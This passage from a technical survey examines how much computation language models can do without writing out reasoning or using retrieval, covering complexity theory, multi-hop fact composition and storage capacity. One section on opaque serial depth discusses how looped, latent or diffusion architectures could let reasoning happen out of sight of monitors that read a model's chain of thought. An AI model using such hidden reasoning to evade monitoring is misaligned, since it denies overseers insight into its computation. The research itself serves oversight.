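| NL | the same memory plus guessing, where one lucky series of guesses is enough for a "yes" |
| P | running time that grows polynomially |

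Each class contains the one above it. Theorists widely believe that NL contains problems outside TC⁰, but that is a conjecture.

The transformer, the architecture behind nearly all large language models, has a fixed number of layers, so a longer input makes its computation wider but no deeper. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, everything it can compute in one forward pass lies within the complexity class TC⁰. *Let Me Think!* (2025) takes this as evidence that such a model cannot directly tell whether two points are connected for graphs of all sizes.

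A chain of thought adds depth because each new token starts another pass that can use the previous tokens. A very short chain adds little. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that a single written step leaves the model within TC⁰, and Merrill and Sabharwal show the same for chains whose length grows only logarithmically with input length. According to the survey *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), longer chains let transformers solve problems in L and then P, and chains of unlimited length let them simulate any computer program.

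The flow of information can be a bottleneck, as well as depth. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) analyses an idealised model that can carry only a fixed amount of information forward from one part of its input to the rest. To decide which of two symbols is more common in a list, that model must write a number of tokens proportional to the list's length, even though a TC⁰ circuit can solve the same problem with a single gate. A forecast of how much a model must write therefore depends on whether depth or the flow of information limits it first.

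### The reachability theorem

Gai and colleagues used these classes to prove that some scaffolds can solve a problem that a single model cannot. The problem is reachability, the one-way-street problem above, on a graph of *N* points. The model inside the scaffold only looks up whether an arrow leads from one given point to another, which is an AC⁰ computation. The scaffold keeps lists of the points it has visited and the points it has just reached, and calls the model to check for arrows leading out of the points it has just reached. It needs at most *N*² calls to solve the problem on any such graph.

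The student is given the whole graph and must answer by itself. It may write a chain of *c* log₂(*n* + 1) tokens, where *n* is the length of the input and *c* is any fixed whole number. By the theorem, if NL is not contained in TC⁰, no such student solves reachability on all inputs.

The proof works because there are few short chains. With an alphabet of two symbols and *c* = 1, there are about *n* possible chains, and for any fixed alphabet and any fixed *c* the number grows only polynomially. A circuit could therefore contain a separate part for every possible chain. Each part checks whether the student would write that chain and whether it ends in "yes", and a final OR gate combines the results. This adds only two layers, so if the student solved reachability, reachability would be in TC⁰. Reachability is NL-complete, meaning simple circuits can convert every problem in NL into it, so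 all of NL would then be in TC⁰, which contradicts the assumption.

The theorem covers much less than the scaffolds people use. For a graph of 100 points, the input has about 10,000 entries and log₂ *n* is about 13. With *c* set to 1,000, a student's chain of 13,000 tokens would still count as short, yet it could be long enough to write out the whole search. The theorem only shows that for any fixed *c*, the student must fail on some inputs, possibly enormous ones. Gai and colleagues note that their argument sets no sharp threshold for longer chains. It therefore leaves open whether a model that reasons at length in one call can absorb a search scaffold.

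The number of sequential steps a task requires helps explain why sampling and searching are different kinds of aid. According to Gai and colleagues' summary, *Let Me Think!* shows that, assuming a standard conjecture about circuits, one long chain can solve a connectivity problem that a majority vote over polynomially many short chains cannot, because the problem needs more sequential steps and extra votes only add chains in parallel.

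### How much fits into real models

A transformer with a fixed number of layers can handle larger inputs than theorems about ever-growing inputs may suggest. Merrill and Sabharwal design a transformer that uses path doubling to determine whether one point in a graph can be reached from another. For a graph of *N* points, it needs 18 + 2 log₂ *N* layers, with the logarithm rounded up. With 32 layers it can handle 128 points, and with 80 layers about 2.1 billion.

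The second figure leaves out the *N*³ blank filler tokens that the design also needs to hold its intermediate results. That is about 2.1 million tokens for 128 points, and about 10²⁸ for 2.1 billion points. Filler gives a model room for more parallel work without adding sequential steps, which may also explain why meaningless filler text helped Claude Opus 4.5 a little when it had to answer mathematics problems immediately.

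Merrill and Sabharwal also tested what transformers can learn. They used sequences of shuffles of five objects, drawn from a set of 60 called A₅, and trained networks to give the combined effect of all the shuffles so far without writing any working. Pairs of neighbouring shuffles can be combined first, as with the 1,024 numbers, so depth should grow with the logarithm of the sequence's length. After training on 100 million sequences, the best networks of each size fitted this line:

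layers needed = 4.8 log₂(length) − 15.8

By this formula, a 12-layer network can follow about 55 shuffles and a 24-layer network about 310. Extra width helped far less. Doubling it in six-layer networks added about seven shuffles.

He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, got different numbers on the same problem. Their networks followed about 8 shuffles with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight, whereas Merrill and Sabharwal's formula gives only about 31 for eight layers. The number of shuffles in He and colleagues' results grows roughly with the square of the number of layers, which is slower than the formula's exponential growth. Three points are too few to establish a law, and the two groups trained and scored their networks differently. But the disagreement shows that it is risky to apply one experiment's number of steps per layer to another.

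### Finding the depth by experiment

Researchers can estimate the required depth by experiment, varying how much working a model writes and seeing when it starts to succeed. Gai and colleagues did this with 20-operator expressions in arithmetic modulo 11, where only the remainder after division by 11 counts. The prescribed solution evaluated one operator at a time, always the leftmost one that was ready, so it had exactly 20 steps.

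A separate three-layer transformer was trained for each *L* to write the first *L* steps and then give the answer. In the scaffold, the model proposed 16 candidates for the next step, and a perfect verifier accepted one that matched the prescribed solution or backtracked if none did. Accuracy with the scaffold was high for every *L*. Without the scaffold, accuracy was far lower for models trained to write only a short chain, but it rose with *L* and jumped between 18 and 19 written steps to the level reached with the scaffold.

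After 18 steps, two operations remain before the answer, and after 19, one remains. The simplest reading is that this model could do one operation without writing it down, but not two. The experiment therefore gives an estimate of 19 required written steps for a single call with a chain of thought, given this model and this way of writing.

If the operators form a balanced tree, a solver can work out independent parts of the expression together in about five rounds, so this result doesn't show that the task has a serial depth of 19 or 20. The prescribed chain takes more steps because it simplifies one part at a time. A model trained to simplify several parts per step might jump much earlier.

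A jump can also occur because training fails to find a solution that the network could represent. He and colleagues trained models to write only every *k*th result in a sequence of shuffles, so that each pass had to combine *k* of them. These models did no better than chance, and only a model that wrote every result succeeded. Yet their four-layer networks could follow about 30 shuffles in a single pass when training gave them the right answer at every position, so they should have had more than enough layers to combine two or three.

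Another test used a group of shuffles called A₄ × Z₅, for which a shallow circuit can solve the task at any length. Models without a chain of thought still got only a quarter of the long sequences right, because training did not find that circuit.

### Counting the steps inside a model

The other half of the comparison is how many steps a model can take before it has to write something down. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) defines a measure of this, called opaque serial depth, to help people who monitor models by reading their reasoning. It is the length of the longest computation a model can do without passing through an intermediate step that people can interpret. For an ordinary transformer, the interpretable steps are the tokens, so the measure covers one forward pass.

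The length is defined as the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function as the network. Each gate can combine two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one number. The circuit's size may grow only polynomially with the number of parameters. Without that limit, a giant table of every input and its answer would count as a shallow circuit.

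Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a real model, but any circuit that computes the same function gives an upper bound on the minimum depth. The paper's algorithm starts at each interpretable point, works back through the model's operations and adds up the depth along the longest route, stopping wherever it meets another interpretable point. An operation that combines *n* numbers counts as log₂ *n* steps, rounded up, because combining 1,024 numbers in pairs takes 10 rounds.

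They work through a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons and one output:

- The first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies an activation function, which takes 2 steps.
- The second multiplies four values by weights, adds them in two rounds and applies the activation function, which takes 4.
- The output multiplies four values and adds them, which takes 3.

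The total depth is 9. The same method gives a depth of 4,490 for the smallest Gemma 3 model analysed (1 billion parameters, 26 layers) and 11,662 for the largest (27 billion parameters, 62 layers). Depth therefore grows much more slowly than parameter count. These figures are hand calculations at each model's maximum input length. An automatic calculator takes seconds and gives bounds about 28% higher, because it misses some shortcuts.

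*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) proposed a more specific rule for which steps count as interpretable. The outputs must start out with meanings learned from human-understandable data such as text, code or images. Developers must not add new kinds of output, such as raw internal vectors, or train the model to use its tokens as a code for something else. Ordinary reinforcement learning is allowed, even if it makes the reasoning hard to read. The rule lets developers work out a model's opaque serial depth before they train it.

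The new counting rules also treat any function of two 32-bit values as a single gate and allow up to 10²⁶ gates in all. The depth bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model falls from 4,490 to 1,954 because the new count packs pairs of 16-bit numbers together, merges successive operations into one gate and does some of the normalisation in parallel with other work. A raw depth figure therefore means little without the rules used to calculate it.

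Some steps also matter more than others. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, two small normalisation routines in each of 61 layers contribute about 12,200 steps in total, though each routine works on only 16 numbers and uses nothing the model has learned. Sheffield and colleagues consider the resulting high score a flaw in their measure.

### Loops, hidden reasoning and diffusion

A forecast based on a fixed number of layers fails if the next model runs its layers more than once before it outputs anything. A looped transformer repeats some or all of its layers for each token, and looping the whole pass *k* times multiplies its depth by *k*. A model with latent reasoning feeds its internal vectors back in as input instead of outputting a token, and a thousand such steps allow a thousand times the depth of one pass. If a model can also store uninterpretable memories and build on them later, Brown-Cohen and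 colleagues find that its number of layers and input length no longer bound its depth.

Looping changes which gains a model could absorb without written reasoning. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a model can solve graph reachability with a number of loops that grows only with the logarithm of the input length, while a chain of thought that grows at the same rate probably cannot. Such a model might absorb the search in Gai and colleagues' theorem without writing it out.

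OpenAI's Astra may be an early commercial example of a looped transformer. Sheffield and colleagues cite reports that it is one, and a statement by OpenAI's chief scientist that its computation is less than twice as deep as GPT-4's. The post *Recurrent KV cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth* adds that limiting loops per token may not limit total depth. In some looped designs, a token's early layers can read what the late layers stored for previous tokens, so hidden reasoning could continue across the whole answer.

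DiffusionGemma shows how much the result can depend on what counts as interpretable. Instead of writing from left to right, this Google model starts with a block of random tokens and revises all of them together over as many as 48 rounds. Each round passes on both the current tokens and a set of internal vectors. Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, calculated these upper bounds with the automatic calculator:

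| Model | Opaque serial depth | Compared with Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B, which writes one token at a time | 21,235 | 1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can interpret what each round passes on | 23,571 | 1.1 times |
| DiffusionGemma, if they cannot | 608,016 | 28.6 times |

The largest figure is based on all 48 rounds, but the model usually stops after 12 to 16, which would reduce the figure to about a third. Engels and colleagues also replaced the vectors with versions that kept only the eight most likely tokens at each position, and performance did not drop. That supports the lower figure for monitoring. Whether people can read the intermediate results matters less for internalization, because the model can revise its answer up to 48 times either way and so has the same computation available.

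### From bounds to a prediction

To show that a model can't do a task in one pass, a forecaster needs to show that the task's minimum depth exceeds the model's maximum depth. The methods so far mostly give a maximum for both. Opaque serial depth limits how many sequential steps the model can take, and a dependency graph shows how many steps are enough for the task, though a shorter method may exist. A model with a bound of 4,490 steps might therefore still do a task whose graph has a path of 5,000. It might also fail at a task with a path of 20, because it may not have learned to use its depth that way.

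The two counts also use different units. A step in a dependency graph might be "combine two shuffles", while a step in Gemma's depth is a single multiplication or addition. In Merrill and Sabharwal's experiment, each extra round of combining shuffles required 4.8 more layers. Sheffield and colleagues count about 75 steps per layer in the smallest Gemma 3, and at that rate each round would take roughly 360 elementary steps.

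A task's true minimum is harder to get than either maximum. For reachability, it depends on an unproved conjecture, and even then the theorem only says that the model will fail on some sufficiently large input. Benchmark inputs are of ordinary size, and a model can score well on a benchmark while failing on the worst ones. A paper by He and colleagues partly addresses this by defining a task's ceiling as the best average accuracy that any circuit of fixed depth can reach. For long sequences of A₅ shuffles, the ceiling is chance, 1 in 60 (about 1.7%). When they erased the written chain of a model that had solved every length tested, its accuracy dropped from 100% to between 1.5% and 1.9%.

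No one knows the highest accuracy a model could reach on real mathematics benchmarks in a single pass, without writing out its reasoning. He et al. tested four open models on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by replacing their reasoning with filler and making them answer at once. Accuracy fell by 52 to 60 percentage points, to between 13% and 33%. Larger models solved more problems this way, but the drop was about the same at every size. These results describe today's models, and a better trained model of the same depth might score higher.

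There is good reason to expect some improvement of that kind. Xin's models dropped to chance on four swaps when they had to answer immediately, even though a model that combines swaps in pairs needs only two rounds. Without a chain of thought, Qwen3-32B scored at most 3% on He and colleagues' shuffles, even on sequences of four. *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* (2026) found that an extra training objective let fine-tuned models do at least five times as many silent steps as before. So training, rather than the architecture, had limited the number of silent steps that researchers observed earlier.

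Depth itself should grow slowly if developers keep the standard design. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that it rises with about the eighth root of training compute. If compute grows fivefold a year, depth grows by about 22% a year and doubles in three to four years. What that buys is very uncertain. For an 80-layer model, Merrill and Sabharwal's formula implies that one year's growth would let it follow sequences of shuffles about 13 times as long. The pattern in He and colleagues' results implies about 1.5 times. (Both are extrapolations far beyond the networks tested.)

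To forecast a particular task, a forecaster would have to start with the unaided condition and the size of a typical problem. The next step would be to find the most parallel method available and train models of several depths from the same family, trying hard to get them to carry out its rounds silently. The forecaster would then measure how many rounds each model can do. The resulting curve should predict the result for a model that wasn't used to fit it. Merrill and Sabharwal's formula comes closest to this. It predicts that a 24-layer network will lose track after about 310 shuffles and that 28 layers will be enough for 512, provided that both networks are trained on the same kind of data that Merrill and Sabharwal used.

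## Do larger models get better at combining facts without writing out steps?

A model may correctly state that John Lennon performed "Imagine" and that his spouse was Yoko Ono, yet fail to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine" without writing out the steps. In this two-hop question, the first hop leads to a bridge entity, Lennon, and the second leads from Lennon to the answer. A network with dozens of layers should easily fit two lookups in a row, so theoretical limits on depth are unlikely to explain the failure.

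The compositionality gap is the share of two-hop questions that a model gets wrong, among those where it answers both component questions correctly. If a model knows both facts for 200 questions and answers 120 of them correctly, its gap is 40%. "Unaided" here means that the model answers immediately, with no chain of thought.

### The claim about GPT-3

Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named the compositionality gap in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*. They tested the GPT-3 family, whose largest model has 175 billion parameters, on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that the larger models improved faster at recalling single facts than at combining them, so the gap did not shrink with size.

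Two-hop scores can rise a lot while the gap stays constant. Suppose a small model knows both facts for 20% of the questions and combines them for 12%, while a large one knows both for 60% and combines them for 36%. The large model's two-hop score is three times as high, but the gap is 40% for both, because each fails on 40% of the questions whose facts it knows. The measure may also be a little unfair to large models, because they are tested on more obscure facts that the small models did not know. A fairer comparison would use only questions whose facts every model knows.

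Press and colleagues also proposed a remedy called self-ask, in which the model writes a follow-up question, gets an answer and continues. Self-ask is a scaffold when a search engine answers the questions, and much the same as a chain of thought when the model answers them itself.

### What later models showed

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) measured the gap in newer models, using 100 questions from each of four tasks: translating a word's antonym into Spanish, adding 100 to a number and doubling the result, naming the capital of the country where a park is, and giving the birth year of a book's author. The gap fell from 72% at 1 billion parameters to 39% at 405 billion in the Llama 3 family, and from 74% at 1 billion to 49% at 32 billion in the OLMo 2 family.

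So the gap shrank with size, but by less and less, and the 405-billion-parameter Llama model did no better than the 70-billion-parameter one. The larger model was instruction-tuned, though, and a test of a few hundred questions could easily miss a five-point difference. Over the whole Llama range, the log-odds of combining two known facts rose by about 0.5 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Even if that average rate continued, cutting the gap to 10% would take a model roughly 2,000 times the size of the largest Llama.

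Reasoning models had smaller gaps. The gap was 31% for DeepSeek-R1, compared with 41% for DeepSeek-V3, and 18% for o4-mini, compared with 49% for GPT-4o. But the reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so these figures measure how much writing out steps narrows the gap.

Some apparent successes may not involve combining facts. Asked which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model can guess "United States" because her name often appears near it. Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, built a test that removes most such shortcuts. They searched about 4.8 billion documents and kept only questions whose starting entity and answer never appeared together in any of them. They consider Press and colleagues' questions prone to shortcuts,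 so the original gap may be an underestimate.

In tests of 41 models, the ability to combine known facts without writing out steps improved only marginally with size. Accuracy with a chain of thought improved more clearly, so the benefit of writing out steps can grow even as models get slightly better without them. The type of bridge, the intermediate answer that links two facts, mattered far more than size. The best models combined over 80% of known facts when the bridge was a country, but only about 6% when it was a year. Of the 7,232 questions, 6,975 have a year as the bridge and only 166 have a country, so an average over the whole set mostly reflects questions about years.

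Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, tested 19 models on real-world questions and concluded more cautiously that the difference between answering with and without a chain of thought "may be reducing with model scale". To rule out shortcuts completely, they also taught Llama 3 8B invented facts, such as a fictional person's favorite programming language, and asked who created that language. The model answered about 20% of these questions correctly without a chain of thought, compared with about 65% when asked about the language directly. When both facts were invented and came from separate documents, its accuracy was no better than chance. Models can therefore combine facts without writing out steps, but their accuracy depends heavily on how they learned the facts.

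### Three facts or more

Longer chains are harder. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Layer-Order Inversion*, sorted questions from a benchmark called MQuAKE by whether two models knew all the component facts and whether they combined them correctly. Their counts give these gaps:

| Model | Two hops | Three hops | Four hops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 56% | 73% | 81% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | 41% | 59% | 59% |

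The two models are similar in size, but Llama 3 is about three years newer and was trained on far more text. The difference between them is what Khandelwal and Pavlick's average rate would predict for a model about 14 times larger. However, the two models know different facts, and these questions were not filtered for shortcuts.

For recent large models, the best evidence comes from *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026), which tested models from the DeepSeek, Kimi and Nemotron families with reasoning turned off. Each question chained together facts from Wikidata, all of which the model knew. The models correctly answered 37% to 64% of the two-hop questions, which require one join between facts, and at most 12% of those with four or more hops. A model that made each join correctly 64% of the time, independently, would answer 26% of four-hop questions, which require three joins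 (0.64³ ≈ 0.26). Accuracy therefore fell faster than it would if each additional join were equally hard.

The same models did much better when the facts were in the prompt. Detkov and colleagues gave every entity an invented name, so the models could not rely on memory, and mixed in 16 decoy chains. All three models correctly answered every two-hop question and at least 94% of the three-hop ones. At six hops, Kimi scored 29% and the other two were at chance. Models can evidently combine facts over two or three hops without writing out steps, and most of the difficulty at that length comes from having to retrieve the facts from memory.

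Smaller models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt states them. Allen-Zhu (2026), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models of 1.3 to 8 billion parameters from scratch, mostly on a trillion tokens of text. The prompt listed the birth years of three people, said that each of three more people was born in the same year as a named person from the first group, and asked when one of the second group was born. Nearly all the models scored within five percentage points of the one-third expected from guessing among the three years, although they recalled a directly stated birth year almost perfectly. Only the 8-billion-parameter transformers did better, at about 50%, and most of their advantage disappeared when 500 tokens of unrelated text separated the statements.

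### Does the bridge arrive too late?

One explanation is that the model identifies the bridge in layers after those that store the second fact. Information moves only forward through the layers, so the model can't then retrieve that fact. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) tested this by copying a model's internal state from a later layer into an earlier one and continuing the computation from there, so the model could use the earlier layers again. According to Venuto and Venuto's *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026), this produced the right answer in up to 66% of cases that had failed.

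The order in which layers store facts can't be the whole problem, because when Balesni and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B to store first-hop facts in its lower layers and second-hop facts in higher ones, its accuracy at combining two invented facts stayed close to chance. Models also don't always work through the hops in order. When Llama 3 answered four-hop questions correctly, Liu and colleagues could often read the final answer from its internal state at an earlier layer than the first bridge. They did not see this in two-hop questions, so models may still work through those roughly in order.

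Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, argues that the bridge often has the wrong form. Training a model on a new fact, such as a person now being a citizen of Japan, teaches it to output the word "Japan". But the second hop, naming that country's head of state, needs the internal state the model has when it reads about Japan. When Shi replaced the bridge with that state in Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy on one form of the test rose to about 55%, from between 21% and 28% depending on how the model had learned the fact.

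Shi then added a term to the training loss that pulls the phrase "the person's country of citizenship" towards the state the original model has when it reads the country's name. The training used no two-hop questions. These are the scores on questions whose first fact was new and whose second fact came from the model's original training:

| How the model learned the first fact | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Qwen2.5, 14 billion |
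|---|---|---|
| Original training (with the original fact) | 54% | 61% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 30% | 38% |
| Fine-tuning with Shi's added term | 71% | 78% |

Doubling the model's size added 7 or 8 points in each row, while changing the training loss added about 40 points at either size. Balesni and colleagues had also tried extra loss terms for the bridge, without success, but their terms pulled the bridge towards the word itself.

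Part of the gap for facts learned in original training seems to have the same cause. On questions where the 7-billion-parameter model already knew both facts, retraining it on the first fact with Shi's method raised accuracy from 75% to 89%. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same text lowered accuracy to 57%.

### Or are there too few examples?

The second explanation is that ordinary text contains too few examples of facts being combined. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, using biographies of 100,000 fictional people, each with a friend and an enemy. The training text gave single facts about everyone, but included combined facts, such as the birthday of someone's friend, for only one group. On questions about the other group, the larger models did no better. Models with 124, 354 and 774 million parameters all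 correctly answered 93% or 94% of questions about a single fact and about 1% of questions that required combining two.

Adding combined facts to the training text raised two-hop accuracy on new questions about the first group to as much as 76%, but it never helped with the second group. The improvement also required at least some of the added examples to leave out the bridge. When every example named it, as a chain of thought does, accuracy remained at 2%. Three-hop accuracy stayed at about 1% throughout, so the models had not learned a general method of combining facts.

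Karmim and colleagues conclude that a model must see combined facts about a person before it can combine that person's facts itself. Venuto and Venuto found a way around this in a small eight-layer transformer. They added a second copy of each individual fact to the training data with a placeholder token in front, which moved the fact to the position that the second hop occupies in a two-hop question. The model saw 95% of the facts in combinations and the other 5% only individually. With the added copies, its accuracy at combining the held-out 5% rose from near zero to 100%.

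The model still needed combined examples of the other facts, and it failed on the held-out facts if they were the only ones that appeared in the new position. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) got two-hop answers without any combined examples by also training the model to map each bridge entity to itself. Venuto and Venuto could not reproduce that result in their more complex setting. All of these experiments used artificial data, and it is unclear how a developer would put ordinary prose into the right position.

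Training after the main run also affects how well a model combines facts. In *Composition Collapse*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) compared models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on questions such as which of two inventions came first, counting only cases where a model reliably knew both dates. Qwen3-8B failed none of these, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct failed 12% and DeepHermes-3 failed 47%, although they recalled facts about equally reliably. These rates come from roughly 20 questions per model, and the underlying base models differ. In a better-controlled test, reinforcement learning on one base model cut failures on four-fact questions by 45 to 62 percentage points, while the reliability of its knowledge changed by no more than 3. The improvement carried over only weakly to questions with numbers of facts not used in training.

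### A change of architecture

Both explanations suggest that letting the model use the same layers twice could help. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer and found that its lower layers identified the bridge correctly. Its upper layers had not learned to look up the second fact, because when the model recalled a single fact, the lower layers found the answer and the upper layers only turned it into output. Zhang and colleagues then made the top four layers share parameters with the bottom four. The upper layers could now look up any fact the lower layers had learned, and the model combined facts it had previously seen only separately.

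Other architecture changes have not helped. Allen-Zhu tried three kinds of linear model, which replace attention with a fixed-size memory, and hybrids of linear models and transformers. None answered the birth-year question reliably. Looping has worked so far in small models, but would need testing at the scale of Kimi or DeepSeek before anyone could rely on it for a forecast.

### How far the claim held

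The claim about GPT-3, taken literally, did not hold for later models. The gap fell by 33 points across the Llama 3 family, which a forecaster who expected a constant gap would have missed. But the gap was no smaller at 405 billion parameters than at 70 billion, so extrapolating the fall from 1 to 70 billion would also have given a wrong forecast. Later results do support the weaker claim that size alone does not close the gap. The large models in Detkov and colleagues' test still failed 36% to 63% of two-hop questions whose individual facts they could recall.

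Training predicts the gap better than size does, at least in experiments that vary one and hold the other fixed. Size seems to help mainly when the training data already teaches a model to combine facts. That would explain why accuracy rose steadily with size in the small synthetic models of *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) but stayed near zero in those of Karmim and colleagues. Architecture may matter as much as training, but most of the evidence comes from one kind of change to small networks.

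The evidence on training has a similar weakness, since none of these experiments changed the pretraining data of a frontier-sized model. Still, it is a reason to doubt that a flat trend will continue. If developers start training on combined facts, or on facts in a form that the second hop can use, a gap that barely changed across a large range of model sizes could narrow within one model generation.

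## How much information must a model store to do without retrieval?

Tests of whether a model can combine facts count only the questions whose component facts it already knows. Models often don't know the facts a question requires, and a search tool helps by fetching them. To absorb that gain, a model would have to store the facts in its weights. "Unaided" here means closed-book, with the model answering in one call without search. Some of the tests below require an immediate short answer, while others let the model reason first.

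### What a search supplies

A model may need search because it never stored a fact, because it stored the fact but fails to recall it, or because the fact is newer than its training data. More parameters and training text can fill in missing facts, and better prompting can improve recall, but scale cannot supply facts that did not exist when training ended.

Models fairly often fail to recall facts they have stored. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested 201 models on about 1,300 questions, sorted into seven tiers of obscurity. In 30 pairs of the same model with and without a thinking mode, thinking raised the score by an average of 2.3 percentage points, and by 17.3 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. It did not help on the most obscure tier, presumably because the models had not stored those facts. Sampling settings can also hide knowledge. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe,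 Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) points out that common settings discard unlikely tokens, which may include the right answer to an obscure question.

A closed-book score can rise a good deal without the model learning anything, because it also depends on how often the model declines to answer. Epoch AI's *SimpleQA Verified* page reports that, on a test of 1,000 questions about mostly obscure facts, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Gemini 3.1 Pro declined 2%. In August 2026 Epoch AI began telling models that wrong guesses carry no penalty, and the average rate of declining fell from 15% to under 1%.

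*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tests facts newer than training by asking about the previous 90 days, though some of these facts leak early. *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026) tested facts that had changed. Search raised accuracy by 27.0 points for Qwen3-8B and by 42.1 for the larger gpt-oss-120b. The two models had similar closed-book scores, so most of that difference must come from how well each used its search results. On sports questions, models gave the outdated answer 20.2% of the time when they relied on search-result snippets, but in only 1 of 48 cases when they cited a page they had opened.

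### Bits per parameter

How much a model can store is easiest to measure with invented facts, because researchers know exactly how much information these contain. In 2024, Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models from scratch on generated biographies of up to 20 million fictional people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, major and employer. With 67,200 possible birth dates, a date carries log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits, and a whole biography carries about 48 bits, not counting the name. The researchers used each model's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divided this by its parameter count.

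Models of many shapes and sizes stored about 2 bits of information per parameter, as long as training presented each fact 1,000 times in varied wording. With 100 exposures per fact, capacity fell to 1 bit per parameter. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 16 did not reduce capacity, but storing it in 4 bits cut capacity to 0.7 bits per parameter.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, got a higher figure by another method. They trained small models, of up to 20 million parameters, on strings of 64 random tokens. Each string carries 704 bits, and nothing in one string helps to predict another, so a model can improve only by memorizing. They measured how many bits the trained model could save by compressing its training data. As they added strings, the total rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Doubling the numerical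 precision of the parameters raised capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

Neither figure holds in every setting. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) followed the method of Morris and colleagues but had its models memorize random labels, and measured about 0.8 bits per parameter. For question answering, 2 bits per parameter is probably the best guide, because the models that yielded that figure could answer questions about what they had stored, whereas reciting a random string doesn't require that flexibility.

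All of a model's parameters count toward how much it can store, including those it leaves idle. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters for each token. Allen-Zhu and Li tested one that used 8.8% at a time, and its capacity was only 1.3 times lower than that of an ordinary model of the same total size. Li found the same in released models, where total size accounts for 67% of the variation in scores and active size for 41%. Developers can therefore add storage without adding much computation per token.

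### Exposure may run out before capacity

Suppose a model has to store a billion facts of 50 bits each, about as much as a billion of those fictional biographies. That is 50 billion bits, or 25 billion parameters at 2 bits each. The requirement changes a lot with the training conditions:

| Training conditions | Bits per parameter | Parameters for 50 billion bits |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings (Morris and colleagues) | 3.6 | 14 billion |
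| 1,000 exposures per fact (Allen-Zhu and Li) | 2 | 25 billion |
| 100 exposures per fact (the same) | 1 | 50 billion |
| 100 exposures, mixed with seven times as much junk text (the same) | 0.05 | 1 trillion |

The bottom row is closest to training on the open web, where most text contains no fact that anyone will ask about. With 1,000 exposures, the same junk did far less damage. So did a marker in front of the useful text, much like a website's name, which reduced the loss from a factor of 20 to a factor of 2. The models learned by themselves that text with the marker was worth storing. (All of this comes from small models, and scaling it up to a trillion parameters is only illustrative.)

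A 25-billion-parameter model is small by current standards, but exposing it to each fact often enough takes a lot of training data. If each mention of a fact takes 50 tokens, presenting a billion facts 1,000 times each takes 50 trillion tokens, more than three times the 15 trillion that Meta used to train Llama 3 8B. Finding a thousand differently worded mentions of a fact that the web mentions only five times is harder still.

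### Kandpal and colleagues on rare facts

In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2023), Kandpal, Deng and colleagues measured the effect of exposure in real models. They used software to identify people, places and other entities in 2.1 terabytes of training text. For each question in two standard sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, they counted the documents that mention both the answer and the question's main entity. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Florence and Dante. The count is rough, since only 33% of a hand-checked sample of 300 documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it.

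Accuracy rose steeply with the number of relevant documents. BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions that had around 10 relevant documents and over 55% of those that had around 10,000. The models saw four worked examples and had to answer immediately.

Rare questions do not seem to be inherently harder, since people who could see the relevant text did best on the questions with the fewest documents. To test for a causal effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model, deleted every relevant document for a sample of questions, and trained it again. The deletions removed about 30% of the training text. Accuracy dropped sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents but hardly changed on those that had few, because the original model was already doing badly on them.

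Lack of capacity doesn't explain these failures well. At 2 bits per parameter, BLOOM-176B could store about 350 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion. The model still missed three-quarters of the TriviaQA questions that had about 10 relevant documents in its training data. If a third of those documents state the answer, the model had seen each answer three or four times. Larger models did better on rare facts, perhaps because they learn more from each exposure, not because the smaller ones ran out of capacity.

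Retrieval largely removed the problem. When Kandpal and colleagues put the right Wikipedia passage into the prompt, accuracy rose sharply, most of all on rare questions, and the models did better on rare facts than on common ones, as people do. When a standard keyword search supplied three paragraphs instead, the models still beat their closed-book scores at every level of rarity, though the search was slightly worse at finding rare facts.

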